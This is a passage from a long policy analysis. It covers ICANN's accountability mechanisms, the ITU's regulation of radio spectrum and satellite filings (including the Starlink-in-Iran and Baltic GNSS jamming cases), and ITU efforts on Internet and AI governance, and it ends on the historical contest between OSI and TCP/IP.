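The veto worked because nearly all the groups wanted the same thing and could protect it by withholding consent. Taking action against the board is harder. The Empowered Community can bring its own independent review at ICANN's expense, but as of May 2024 it had never done so, and the conditions for starting one are complex. A group representing trademark owners had tried to fight the grant proposal alone by asking ICANN to reconsider. A board committee dismissed the request because the group had not shown how the proposal harmed it. Susan Payne, who spoke for the group, said that it had looked for partners to share the request but that none had the money.

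### One state's courts

ICANN remained a California corporation after the United States government's departure. Its bylaws allow any court with jurisdiction to enforce a panel's ruling, but DotConnect, whose main office is in Kenya, and Namecheap both went to the Superior Court in Los Angeles. ICANN argued for years over how far panels could bind it. In the .africa case, the appeal court called the panel's ruling "effectively binding" because ICANN had accepted it. That leaves open what would have happened if ICANN had refused. The Namecheap judgment went further because a court upheld the panel's findings after ICANN had contested its duty to follow the recommendations.

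The arbitrators in the .africa case wrote that, if ICANN admitted its reviews were only advisory, legislators or the executive might create a compulsory process. The US government still supervised ICANN at the time. The board accepted the .africa ruling within a week, but took 17 months over the .persiangulf ruling, which came after supervision had ended. Two cases are too few to establish that the end of supervision caused the longer delay, particularly since the second panel had asked for more.

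ICANN's independence is awkward for people outside the United States. No government oversees it day to day, but the judges who can order it to keep its promises are in the United States, whose oversight it was meant to outgrow. Without those judges, a claimant who won a ruling against ICANN would depend entirely on the board's willingness to accept it.

### Bekele's case against the docket

In March 2026, Bekele used the review cases to argue against ICANN as a model for governing AI. She was answering Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former chair of one of ICANN's regional user organisations. In her CircleID article, *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she contends that the review process fails to give claimants "a meaningful remedy" even when they win, and that the multistakeholder model can hide capture by powerful interests.

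Her account of her own case is partly right. The panel did find that the board had broken its bylaws, and no tribunal ruled on her allegations of staff misconduct. But she treats those allegations as proven and does not mention that DotConnect passed up a second review. She also omits that DotConnect lacked the support from African governments that it needed to win .africa, however fairly ICANN treated it.

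She also confuses the .persiangulf case with the .gcc case. She writes that the .persiangulf case ended because the claimant, a company in Bahrain, had been legally dissolved since 2018, and that nobody had noticed for eight years. That company was GCCIX, which wanted to run .gcc. ICANN's *Status Update* (2020) lists .gcc and .persiangulf as separate disputes. The Gulf Cooperation Council won the .persiangulf review.

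In February 2024, ICANN asked the panel to dismiss the .gcc case because GCCIX no longer had legal status (ICANN, 2024). A year earlier, GCCIX had promised ICANN and the panel that it would restore its registration within 45 days. The panel dismissed the case in February 2025, finding that GCCIX had lacked the legal capacity to run a top-level domain since at least 2018 (Murphy, *ICANN wins IRP because complainant literally doesn't exist*, 2025). GCCIX restored its registration that April, but a majority of the panel refused to reopen the case. One arbitrator would have let it continue, according to GCCIX's *Claimant's Opposition to ICANN's Motion for Fees and Costs* (2025), and GCCIX appealed. Bekele dates the dismissal to January 2026, but may be referring to a later stage.

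With that case corrected, her general complaint is overstated but has some basis. The Gulf Cooperation Council won its review, and ICANN later rejected .persiangulf. Namecheap's case fits her description well, because the company won before the arbitrators and a court upheld their findings, but it still did not get the price caps back.

Mok replied that he had never held up ICANN as a model. His CircleID article, *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, supports this. In it, he warns against assuming that the Internet and AI should be governed in the same way, and rejects the description of ICANN's accountability as "performative", though he accepts that it is flawed. Bekele then quoted a July 2024 post in which he called ICANN "another potential model", so she had some reason to think he had once been more favourable to the idea.

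Their views were closer than her article implied. Mok accepted her examples and said that on his most cynical days he would not completely object to calling civil society's role in ICANN "decorative". He argued that ICANN had at least included civil society from the beginning, while governments and companies were now making the decisions about AI without it. The 2024 bylaw dispute partly supports him, because the community groups forced the board to back down. But the trademark owners' group could find nobody able to help pay for its challenge, and non-commercial groups usually have less money than trademark owners.

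## ITU: sharing radio frequencies and satellite orbits

Before the 1860s, many international telegrams stopped at the border, where a clerk wrote out the message and handed it to the neighbouring country's telegraph office to send on. In 1865, twenty European states signed a convention in Paris that founded the International Telegraph Union, the ITU's predecessor. They adopted Morse code for international messages and agreed on how to charge for them. Every member's telegraph office earned more when messages went straight through, so the union had little need for penalties.

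In the early 1900s, Guglielmo Marconi's radio company gained by refusing to connect with its rivals. It supplied ships with both equipment and operators, and it told the operators not to exchange messages with stations that used rival equipment, except in emergencies. Marconi had the largest network of shore stations, so shipowners who wanted to reach land had a strong reason to choose his system. In 1902, Prince Heinrich of Prussia reportedly could not send President Theodore Roosevelt a thank-you message on his way home from New York because his ship carried German equipment. Marconi's receivers could pick up the German signals, so a common technical standard would not have helped.

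Germany called a conference in Berlin in 1903 and another in 1906. The second produced a convention that required ships and shore stations to exchange messages whatever radio system the other side used. Britain and Italy, which had agreements with Marconi, resisted at first, and the United States did not ratify the convention until 1912. Governments could impose this requirement on Marconi because he needed their permission to run stations on their coasts and ships. The first international rules for operating radio stations were in an annex to the convention and grew into the Radio Regulations.

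### The Radio Regulations

Two stations on the same frequency can drown each other out even if they have a duty to exchange messages. The Radio Regulations therefore divide the spectrum into bands and allocate each band to one or more uses, such as broadcasting, mobile phones or satellite navigation. Bands are allocated separately for three regions, which are roughly Europe and Africa, the Americas, and Asia and the Pacific. Some uses are secondary, so they must not interfere with the band's primary uses and must accept interference from them. The band from 1,559 to 1,610 megahertz, for example, is allocated to navigation. GPS signals in this band come from satellites some 20,000 kilometres away and are so weak when they reach the ground that a small transmitter can drown them out.

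States change the table of frequency allocations at world radiocommunication conferences. As of 2026, the ITU was preparing the next conference for Shanghai at the end of 2027, with communications around the Moon on the agenda (ITU 2026). Each conference proposes the agenda for the next, so when a new use of radio needs its own allocation, getting one usually takes several years.

Governments, rather than the ITU, issue radio licences. Under the regulations, no person or company may operate a transmitter without a licence from the government of the country responsible for it. If the transmitter could disturb stations abroad, or needs protection from them, the government also reports the transmitter's frequency to the ITU for entry in the Master International Frequency Register. Other countries must avoid causing harmful interference to a station recorded there under the normal rules. In most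 satellite bands, the country that files first has priority. Developing countries feared that richer ones would take all the good orbital positions, so the conferences reserved a share of certain bands for every country.

The register is useful only if the stations in it exist. The Radio Regulations Board, an elected panel that rules on disputes, removed the Chinese satellite network BLMIT-1 from the register in mid-2026, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). ITU staff had asked China to show that the network was still operating and to identify the satellite it used. China did not answer the request or the two reminders that followed.

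### What a satellite filing involves

Suppose a company plans to put 1,000 Internet satellites in low orbit. Only governments can file with the ITU, so Portugal files on the company's behalf in January 2027. It sends the frequencies, power levels and orbits to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU staff who process filings. The Bureau publishes an advance notice for other countries, checks the details against the allocation table and publishes those too. The date the Bureau received the filing determines Portugal's place in the queue.

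Other governments then have four months to reply that the satellites might disturb their own systems. The Board has made an exception for Iran, which could not be expected to reply in time. While Iran was sending no comments in early 2026, the Bureau counted it as objecting to every filing that might affect it. By July, the Bureau was receiving Iran's comments again, and the Board told it to check whether the exception was still necessary.

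Portugal has to negotiate with each affected country, a stage known as coordination. The countries' engineers calculate the expected interference and may agree that the new satellites will use less power, avoid certain frequencies over certain areas, or switch off a beam when two satellites line up. The ITU can help but cannot impose terms. Portugal then asks the Bureau to record the frequencies. If one country still refuses to agree, Portugal can often have the frequencies recorded anyway, but it must immediately stop any harmful interference its satellites cause to that country's system.

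Portugal also has to bring the frequencies into use by January 2034, seven years after filing. A constellation like this one meets that requirement with a single working satellite kept in one of the planned orbits for 90 days. If Portugal misses the deadline, the Bureau cancels the filing and the countries behind it in the queue move up.

### Paper satellites

A place in the queue can be valuable even to someone with no satellites, because it can be sold. Suppose a filing costs 50,000 Swiss francs and an operator in a hurry would pay 10 million for it. Filing is then worthwhile if the chance of finding such a buyer exceeds one in 200. Engineers call satellites that exist only in filings "paper satellites". Around 1990, Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 positions in the geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. After established operators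 objected, Tonga settled for fewer positions and leased some of them out. In 2021, Rwanda filed for constellations totalling more than 327,000 satellites, many times the number then in orbit.

Since 1997, governments have had to tell the ITU who is building and launching a planned satellite. But an operator could still hold a place for thousands of satellites by launching one. In 2019 the world conference added deployment milestones in the bands that large constellations mainly use. The milestones are counted from the end of the seven-year period, and an operator that misses one must reduce the size of its recorded constellation. The table applies the milestones to the Portuguese example.

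| Milestone | Share required in orbit | Maximum constellation if missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years later (January 2036) | 10% | 10 times the number in orbit | 80 in orbit, so 1,000 falls to 800 |
| 5 years later (January 2039) | 50% | 2 times the number in orbit | 300 in orbit, so 800 falls to 600 |
| 7 years later (January 2041) | 100% | the number in orbit | 590 in orbit, so 600 falls to 590 |

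A speculator with one satellite in orbit at the first milestone can keep a claim to at most ten. The milestones make large claims expensive to hold, but they take effect late. The first milestone for Rwanda's 2021 filing would not come until 2030, and countries that filed later have to take its plans into account in the meantime.

Liechtenstein holds one of the older filings, for a constellation called 3ECOM-1. It awarded its high-priority filings to the company Open Cosmos, which called the rights "an important geo-political asset for Europe". The Board had already excused Liechtenstein from the first milestone in 2023, partly because it had a plan for meeting the second, due on 10 June 2026. The operator had been negotiating to launch 24 satellites in May 2026, but the rocket it meant to use failed on another flight in January. Ten days after that failure, the satellite-industry journalist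 Peter B. de Selding reported that Liechtenstein's regulator thought Open Cosmos could meet its 2026 and 2028 deadlines. The operator signed with a new launch company two days after the June deadline, and Liechtenstein asked for another year.

The Board can extend such deadlines for force majeure, meaning an event outside the operator's control that makes it impossible to comply. In July 2026, it asked Liechtenstein to prove that the satellites would have been ready if the rocket had not failed, and put the deadline on hold until its next meeting.

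Australia fared worse at the July meeting, where the Board refused its request for more time. Its operator had ordered an advanced satellite of an unproven design in 2020, and delivery was running four years late. The Board's reason was that the operator had known the risk when it chose the design.

### A board that cannot fine

The ITU's member states elect the Board's 12 members for four-year terms. Africa has three seats, Asia and Australasia together have three, and the other three regions have two each, according to Business News This Week's *Votes for governance and regulatory bodies close elections for key positions* (2026). Members must act independently of their governments and stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country. They approve the detailed procedures for applying the regulations and hear appeals against the Bureau's decisions.

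The Bureau and the Board also consider complaints that a government is breaking the rules. A country that suffers interference normally first contacts the country where it originates, and can ask the Bureau for help if that fails. The Board can then find a breach, urge the offender to stop, arrange talks and publish the case, but it cannot fine anyone or seize a transmitter.

The Board has considerable power over the register because satellite operators need the protection that a recorded frequency brings. This makes the register a control point, in the terms used for ICANN. The Board may remove a frequency if a country has missed a deadline or cannot show that the frequency is in use, but a complaint about Starlink raised the question of whether the Board could also withhold a frequency because a country was using it against the rules.

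### Starlink in Iran

Starlink is the satellite Internet service of the American company SpaceX. Iran never licensed it, but people smuggled terminals into the country and used them on accounts with foreign addresses. Many wanted to get round the government's censorship and Internet shutdowns, and the United States eased its sanctions in 2022 to help Iranians get online. Iran complained to the Board in early 2023, mainly about Norway, which had filed for the satellite system on behalf of itself and the United States.

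According to ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*, Iran showed that a terminal inside the country could connect to the Internet abroad. In October 2023, the Board found that the service was "in direct contravention" of the licensing rule and of two resolutions on satellite services. It asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled immediately.

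The two governments replied that Starlink did not sell or activate terminals in Iran. SpaceX had switched off the terminals that Iran identified, but the United States argued that checking the location of every terminal was impractical for any operator. The Board was unconvinced, because users in Iran received a warning in English and Persian, which suggested that the system could detect their location. SpaceX had also disabled terminals by location in other countries. In late 2025, the Board noted that SpaceX had recently found and switched off more than 2,500 terminals in one area. De Selding reported that Uganda got illegal terminals switched off within 24 hours.

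Norway had a better argument about the wording of the rules. The resolution obliges the country that filed for a satellite system to limit unlicensed terminals "to the extent practicable" and, once another country reports them, to cooperate in solving the problem. It does not explicitly require anyone to disable terminals remotely. The Board acknowledged this but held that the requirement was implied if the operator had the means. Norway was unwilling to impose it on SpaceX without an explicit rule. The states that wrote the resolution could settle the point at a world conference, but until then no court or police force can enforce the Board's interpretation.

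The Board next decided to put the case on a public web page. Both governments objected, so they cared at least a little about being named. But in March 2026 the Board noted that there had been no progress in three years. It found Norway in breach but concluded that it had no authority to suspend a satellite system's frequencies for this kind of violation. The United States thought the Board was exceeding its mandate. In July, Iran again asked for a suspension and got the same answer. Neither Norway nor the United States had replied to its latest complaint, and the Board decided to report the difficulty to the 2027 conference.

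Iran complained that the terminals operated without its permission, not that they caused interference. They did not interfere with radio in Norway or the United States, so radio users in those countries had nothing to gain from switching them off. Iran also had no comparable service to withdraw in retaliation.

### Jamming in the Baltic

Satellite navigation receivers calculate their position from faint satellite signals. Jamming drowns out these signals with noise, while spoofing sends false ones that can make an aircraft appear to be somewhere else. Both violate the Radio Regulations, which forbid unnecessary and misleading transmissions and give special protection to services that lives depend on.

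In November 2024, Estonia asked the Bureau for help after aircraft continuously reported interference with satellite navigation and ships in the Gulf of Finland reported it too. Its letter, *Harmful interferences to GNSS system* (2024), stated that measurements placed the source in Russia. According to a document from Tarbijakaitse ja Tehnilise Järelevalve Amet, Estonia's telecommunications regulator, a monitoring station at Narva, on the Russian border, traced interference in February 2025 by measuring the directions from which it arrived. The station detected two sources, both in Russia's Leningrad Region. The signals covered frequencies used by the American, European, Chinese and Russian navigation systems.

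The Board accepted in March 2025 that measurements had located the source of the interference in Russia, according to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*. That July it noted that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its infrastructure. Lithuania's communications regulator, quoted by gCaptain, said that Russia "didn't deny" the jamming at the meeting and gave the same reason for it. The Board answered that a war between two countries did not entitle either to endanger others.

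Reported cases of interference with aircraft navigation in Poland had by then risen, from 1,908 in October 2024 to 2,732 in January 2025, according to European Council figures published in Inside GNSS. In autumn 2025, the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, concluded that Russia had violated the main treaty on civil aviation, according to the Latvian Civil Aviation Agency. The Board repeated its demand in November.

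Russia continued the interference. In March 2026, the Baltic states reported that it was no longer limited to aircraft at high altitude and was also disrupting mobile phone networks in some areas. Russia met Lithuania that month but had not answered Latvia's reports. By July, Lithuania was also complaining of unanswered reports, and the Board again urged Russia to stop. The *gCaptain* article suggested that the ITU's constitution allows it to withhold new frequency permits from an offending state. The Board has not announced such a step against Russia, and its conclusion in the Starlink case casts doubt on whether it could take one on its own.

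### Why governments comply, and when they stop

Most radio use resembles the case of the two neighbouring broadcasters, where the threat of retaliation kept both within the limit. Direction-finding equipment usually shows where a signal comes from, so governments have reason to settle most disputes before anyone retaliates. Britain, for example, reported interference with a BBC shortwave frequency. China monitored the frequency and gave the Board detailed results, and Britain began daily checks in March 2026. By July, neither had found any further interference.

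The Board can also help when a government has a military reason for jamming. Jordan complained in 2024 that interference from the west was disrupting satellite navigation, and Egypt later reported similar trouble. Israel said at first that it had found no matching source in its territory. After the Bureau brought the three governments together in July 2025, Israel committed to transmit only against an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes. By November the Board had heard of no further complaints and treated the matter as resolved. Israel could still jam in the cases that mattered most to it, which probably made the limits easier to accept.

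Some interference disputes persist even between peaceful neighbours. For years, Italy has allowed FM radio stations to use frequencies that it never cleared with the countries around it, and their signals disturb stations across the border. The source of the interference is well known. In July 2026, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board said it was deeply disappointed by Italy's lack of progress. The European Commission has opened legal proceedings against Italy, and France says Italy responded by suspending talks with France on FM frequencies. If the stations closed, Italian broadcasters would lose their audiences, while much of the benefit would go to listeners abroad.

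The broadcasters' table also shows why Russia is a harder case. In it, a station got 3 points a month while both complied, 4 if it alone broke the limit and 1 if both did. If jamming also protects a state's refineries from drones, and this protection is worth 3 more points a month, the state gets 7 if it alone jams and 4 if its neighbours jam back. Even permanent retaliation then leaves it better off than complying. Only an outside penalty would change its choice, and that penalty would have to reduce its payoff by more than 1 point a month if the neighbours jam back, and by at least 4 if they do not. Estonia's monitoring station makes detection almost certain, but the Board has no such penalty to impose.

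Russia still appeals to the rules when others jam its satellites. In 2026 it complained that transmitters in Ukraine had been disrupting television and other channels on its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025. The Board urged Ukraine to comply with the regulations.

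## ITU: attempts to extend its authority to the Internet and AI

The ITU has a second treaty besides the Radio Regulations, the International Telecommunication Regulations, which covers how operators in different countries connect their networks and pay each other. States agreed on it in Melbourne in 1988, when most international traffic was telephone calls and many operators were state monopolies.

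Suppose that operators in countries A and B agree on a rate of $1 a minute for calls between them and split it equally. Callers in A make 10 million minutes of calls to B, and callers in B make 4 million minutes of calls to A. A's operator owes $5 million for the calls B's operator delivered, and B's owes $2 million, so A's operator pays the difference of $3 million. People in rich countries tended to call poorer countries more than people there called them, so this system brought poorer countries foreign currency.

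Internet companies never adopted the telephone operators' system for paying each other. Two networks of similar size often exchange traffic for free, and a small network usually pays a larger one to carry its traffic to everyone else. As callers moved to services such as Skype, telephone operators lost income, and governments found that their treaty barely covered the networks replacing the telephone system.

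### Dubai, 2012

Governments met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the regulations. European telecoms operators had proposed that the sender of Internet traffic should pay the network that delivers it. Google, for example, would pay to have YouTube videos delivered. The operators argued that they bore the cost of the extra capacity. Similar proposals still come up. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the engineers who write Internet protocols, opposes them in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), arguing that they would raise costs for small operators and harm users in developing countries. A company that had to pay for every video would have less reason to serve people who bring in little advertising revenue.

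Russia, with China, Saudi Arabia and several other states, went further and drafted a proposal to give all states equal rights to manage the Internet, including the names and addresses that ICANN coordinates. The draft leaked during the conference, and its sponsors withdrew it.

The text that reached the final vote was much milder, and its first article excluded the content of communications. But it also called on states to protect the security of networks and to act against bulk unsolicited messages. The United States and its allies feared that a government could use the provision on unsolicited messages to justify inspecting and blocking messages, because nobody can identify spam without looking at it. A non-binding resolution attached to the treaty said that all governments should have an equal role in international Internet governance. The chairman tested support for the resolution late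 one night by asking delegates to raise their nameplates, and some were unsure afterwards whether this had counted as a vote.

The ITU's leaders had promised to proceed by consensus. On the following evening, however, states voted by 77 to 33 to recognise every member state's right of access to international telecommunication services, a right that mattered to countries under American sanctions. The United States then announced that it would not sign. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 (62%) did so, including Russia, China and most of the African and Arab states present. The United States, Japan, India and all the members of the European Union did not sign.

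States can decline a revision of the regulations, so the new text took effect in 2015 only among those that had accepted it, while the others kept to the 1988 version. Internet users noticed no difference, because networks on both sides continued to connect under private contracts. A majority had voted for the revision, but most of the large Internet companies were based in countries that refused to sign.

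### New IP

The ITU can adopt a new standard without a treaty. In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese telecoms operators and China's industry ministry asked it to study "New IP", a replacement for the Internet Protocol. The existing protocol gives each device an address and splits data into packets, which networks forward with no guaranteed delivery time. The proposers argued that remote surgery and holographic calls would need such a guarantee. They also wanted security checks inside the network, and addresses of varying lengths to make it easier for satellites and tiny sensors to connect.

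The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of engineers that maintains the existing protocol, replied that its members were already working on several of the problems and that it saw no evidence that the Internet needed a replacement. Other critics focused on the security checks, because a network that verifies who sent each packet also makes it easier for a government to identify people and cut them off. Huawei denied that this was the purpose, and the early documents contained too little technical detail to settle the argument.

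The engineers' objection was enough to stall the proposal. ITU study groups normally work by consensus, and they did not agree to take it up. Even approval would not have brought New IP into use, because a network that switched first would have lost contact with the others unless somebody paid for equipment to translate between the old and new protocols. The IETF published IPv6, a successor to the Internet's original addresses, in the 1990s, and an ITU resolution encouraging its adoption is still in force.

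A better reason for opponents to worry was that some countries write ITU standards into their laws or purchasing rules. If enough of them had required New IP, manufacturers would have built it, and the ITU's approval would have had an effect even if no operator preferred the new protocol.

### What the ITU does on AI

The ITU's highest body is the plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years to elect the leadership, approve the budget and decide what the organisation should work on. In Bucharest in 2022, it adopted Resolution 214, its first on AI. States gave the ITU a role in AI as it relates to telecommunications and information technology, within its existing mandate, but did not ask it to regulate AI developers.

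In an internal review in 2025, ITU staff counted more than 100 AI activities under that heading, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). The ITU also has over 470 AI standards and related publications, including unfinished work. Many concern the use of AI inside telecoms networks, such as predicting call quality or managing 5G traffic. With ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the ITU has produced an image format that compresses pictures with a neural network. Like other common formats, it needs no enforcement. Another standard sets out how to assess the environmental impact of AI systems, and one study group has started work on the security of AI agents.

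Much of the ITU's other work on AI is training. In October 2025, it launched a course in Geneva where participants from 33 countries studied AI governance and drafted five-year plans. Workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia trained 253 people that year. The ITU also runs AI for Good, a programme with more than 50 UN partners that matches AI projects with problems in fields such as health and farming. Its annual summit and a UN forum on the information society attracted over 12,000 participants from 177 countries in July 2026, according to *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (ITU, 2026). That November in Antalya, the ITU and the presidency of the UN climate conference launched a pledge under which companies and governments promise measurable action on AI's use of energy and resources (ITU, 2026).

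None of the activities in the March 2026 report involves testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. In the closest activity, a group of academic advisers is writing about several topics, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work).

### The Global Dialogue and the scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two new bodies to handle the broader questions about AI. Governments and others discuss AI governance at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise the research. Both bodies cover only non-military uses of AI, and neither can bind states.

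The ITU provides part of the secretariat for both the panel and the Dialogue, together with the UN's technology office and its education and science agency, UNESCO. ITU staff took an active part in selecting the panel's members, who first met online in March 2026. The ITU and UNESCO also coordinated the work for the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 alongside the AI for Good summit. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, where the panel was due to present its first annual report. The ITU can influence such events through its expertise and its contacts with governments, but its staff do not write the panel's conclusions or speak for the governments taking part.

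### Doha, 2026

Resolution 214 came up for revision at the next plenipotentiary conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal decisions. That is 88% of those present, compared with 62% in Dubai. But signing in Doha committed a government to much less, because the states in Dubai were revising a treaty and nobody expected the Doha conference to change one.

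The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the last day but let only authorised users open them. Its public summary, reprinted by IT-Online, has one item on AI. States agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", to support the development of international AI standards, and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. They also agreed to support best practices for more efficient and resilient information and communication technologies. "Interoperable" fits the ITU's traditional work of making systems connect. The summary does not make clear whether "secure" means protecting AI systems from hackers or preventing them from causing harm. It does not mention testing models before release, a duty to report accidents or limits on what developers may build.

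Syria's state news agency, SANA, reported a broader outcome in *بمشاركة سوريا.. الاتحاد الدولي للاتصالات يقر خططه الاستراتيجية والمالية حتى 2030* (2026), saying that states had adopted resolutions on international cooperation in AI governance and cybersecurity. The Final Acts may contain such language. But SANA also reported delegations from all 194 member states, 15 more than attended. Cooperation in governance can also mean no more than holding meetings.

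The public record of the Internet proposals is even thinner. States had submitted proposals on the ITU's role in Internet Protocol networks, the security of the domain name system, Internet addresses and payments between networks. They also disagreed about Resolution 146, which governs the review of the International Telecommunication Regulations. Some wanted to reopen negotiations on the treaty, and others wanted to stop reviewing it. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that a group of African states submitted an amendment to the resolution on 7 November, two days before the conference opened. By then an expert group had completed its review of the regulations. Two earlier groups, which finished in 2018 and 2022, had failed to agree on whether the treaty needed revision.

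The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how states had resolved any of this. It also did not mention a decision to hold another treaty conference like the one in Dubai, which suggests that states did not call one, since that would have been major news for the ITU. They may still have agreed to continue the review.

### What governments want from the ITU

The EU's governments settled their positions in June 2026. They opposed both a new treaty conference and a full revision of the regulations, according to the Council of the EU's *EU-holdninger, der skal indtages med henblik på ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026). On AI, they supported the ITU's role "within its mandate" and gave the AI for Good summits as an example. They also wanted the ITU's output to be consistent with existing rules, and cited the aims of the EU's AI Act, which they had spent years negotiating.

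The United States objects more broadly. In September 2025, the White House's science adviser told the UN Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Yet the United States values the ITU. An American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won a second term as its secretary-general unopposed in Doha. The country also won seats on the Radio Regulations Board and on the ITU Council, which supervises the organisation between conferences.

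Fiona Alexander writes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026) that Europe and the Trump administration worked together in Doha despite their strained relations, and that open fights over Internet governance seemed to be fading. She managed the US government's withdrawal from overseeing ICANN and credits it with weakening the charge that Washington controlled the Internet, so she has an interest in this reading. She also published it a week before the conference ended, while the disputed proposals were still open. But the elections support her point about the balance of power. Russia, which has struggled to win ITU posts since its invasion of Ukraine, won no seat on either body.

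China won seats on both. It has long favoured a larger role for governments in running the Internet, and it calls the UN the main channel for governing AI. But in July 2025 it also proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which might be based in Shanghai.

Developing countries have concentrated on getting practical help. Egypt proposed a resolution directing the ITU's development arm to provide technical assistance and training, mainly for poorer countries, and secured its adoption by answering other governments' concerns, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. These countries also face a more basic problem, since about a quarter of the world's population is still offline. African states did less well in the Doha elections. Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe lost his post as head of the development arm to Nele Leosk of Estonia,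 leaving no African among the ITU's five elected leaders.

### A vote for every state

Supporters of a UN role can point out that many countries have no say elsewhere. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. All 118 have a vote at the ITU. Africa holds 13 of the 48 seats on its new Council, and Asia and Australasia hold another 13, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). Many of these countries will use AI built elsewhere and live with its effects, so they have a fair claim to be heard.

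The same voting rule gives the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, two votes out of 194. A majority could adopt rules for frontier AI over the objections of both, but each could then refuse to apply them, as the United States did with the Dubai text. Countries also tend to vote in regional blocs. Most proposals come through regional organisations, which negotiate a common position before the conference and so leave their members less room to compromise. European governments also prepare this way. Companies, engineers and civil society groups can only observe, although some of them know far more about the technology than the delegates. The Internet Society complains about this, but it has some self-interest because it supports the IETF, whose work an expanded ITU might duplicate.

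Frontier AI also changes quickly compared with the ITU's meeting schedule. States adopted Resolution 214 in October 2022, less than seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next plenipotentiary conference was four years away. The ITU can act faster through its standards assembly, which passed a resolution on AI in New Delhi in 2024, and through its study groups, which meet more often. But these bodies are better suited to setting technical standards than to deciding what the organisation may do, a political decision that normally has to wait for the plenipotentiary conference.

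Even if the ITU made decisions quickly, it would not have access to frontier models. It has no right to inspect them, and developers need nothing from it before training or releasing one. Satellite operators file their plans with the ITU because they want protected frequencies in return. An AI developer would have to provide access voluntarily, or its government would have to compel it, and the American government has made clear that it does not want a UN body in charge.

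The ITU can train officials in Bhutan or help a government write an AI plan without such access, but it does need money. In 2026 its secretariat asked for more to keep up with its AI work. The EU went to the Doha conference seeking to freeze the unit on which member states' contributions are based, with no allowance for inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, a contribution frozen for four years would buy about 8% less by the end. According to InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026), the conference approved a financial plan for 2028 to 2031.

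## Internet protocols and AI agent protocols: who sets the rules

New IP, which Huawei brought to the ITU in 2019, had to compete with the Internet Protocol, which networks everywhere already used. The US Department of Defense had funded the research that produced the Internet Protocol and its companion, the Transmission Control Protocol (together, TCP/IP). In the 1980s, many governments and computer companies expected TCP/IP to give way to Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an official family of standards that ISO designed with the International Telegraph and Telephone Consultative Committee (CCITT), then the ITU's standards arm.

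### Why the official standard lost

Both camps wanted to break data into packets, but they disagreed about how to carry them. IBM and the telephone monopolies wanted the network to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. Many researchers preferred "datagrams", packets that travel separately without a prior connection. According to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013), an international group of researchers submitted a datagram protocol to the CCITT in 1975. The committee, mostly telephone engineers, rejected it as risky and untested. The researchers' chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and joined the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, where he and Bob Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors.

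In 1977, representatives of the British computer industry proposed that ISO start its own committee on networks, partly to help other companies compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Any interested party could take part, and IBM did. Each standard went through four stages of drafting. The computer and telephone engineers could not agree on whether to use datagrams or virtual circuits, so they included both in Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). As a result, manufacturers could follow OSI and still build machines that did not work together.

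OSI had the support of IBM, the European Economic Community and many national governments. Even the United States, which was funding TCP/IP, required its federal agencies to specify OSI when they bought network products. Enforcement began in August 1990, according to *GOSIP overview*, a US government technical report. But the ISO committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone had working products, while TCP/IP's designers revised their protocols as they tested them. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that by the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees were coordinating their work on OSI by email that ran over TCP/IP. The US government dropped its purchasing requirement in May 1995 with a revised standard, *Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies*.

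Russell mainly blames the committees, whose openness let in incompatible aims and delaying tactics. Noel Chiappa, who remembered the events, thought this gave too much weight to procedure. In a mailing-list message, *OSI* (2013), he argued that TCP/IP's existing users mattered a great deal, because a bigger network is more useful to join. The two explanations are compatible, since the committees' slowness gave TCP/IP time to gain users, and after that a buyer who chose only OSI had few others to connect to.

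ARPA used money and pressure as well as persuasion to win TCP/IP its first users. It paid researchers to build the protocol into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983, it stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. Because a single sponsor controlled the network, it could make everyone change at once, which two independent telegraph companies would have found hard to do. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message in which Andrew Sullivan, summarising Russell's later book, wrote that OSI's process was in an important sense more open. TCP/IP's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department.

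### How the IETF decides

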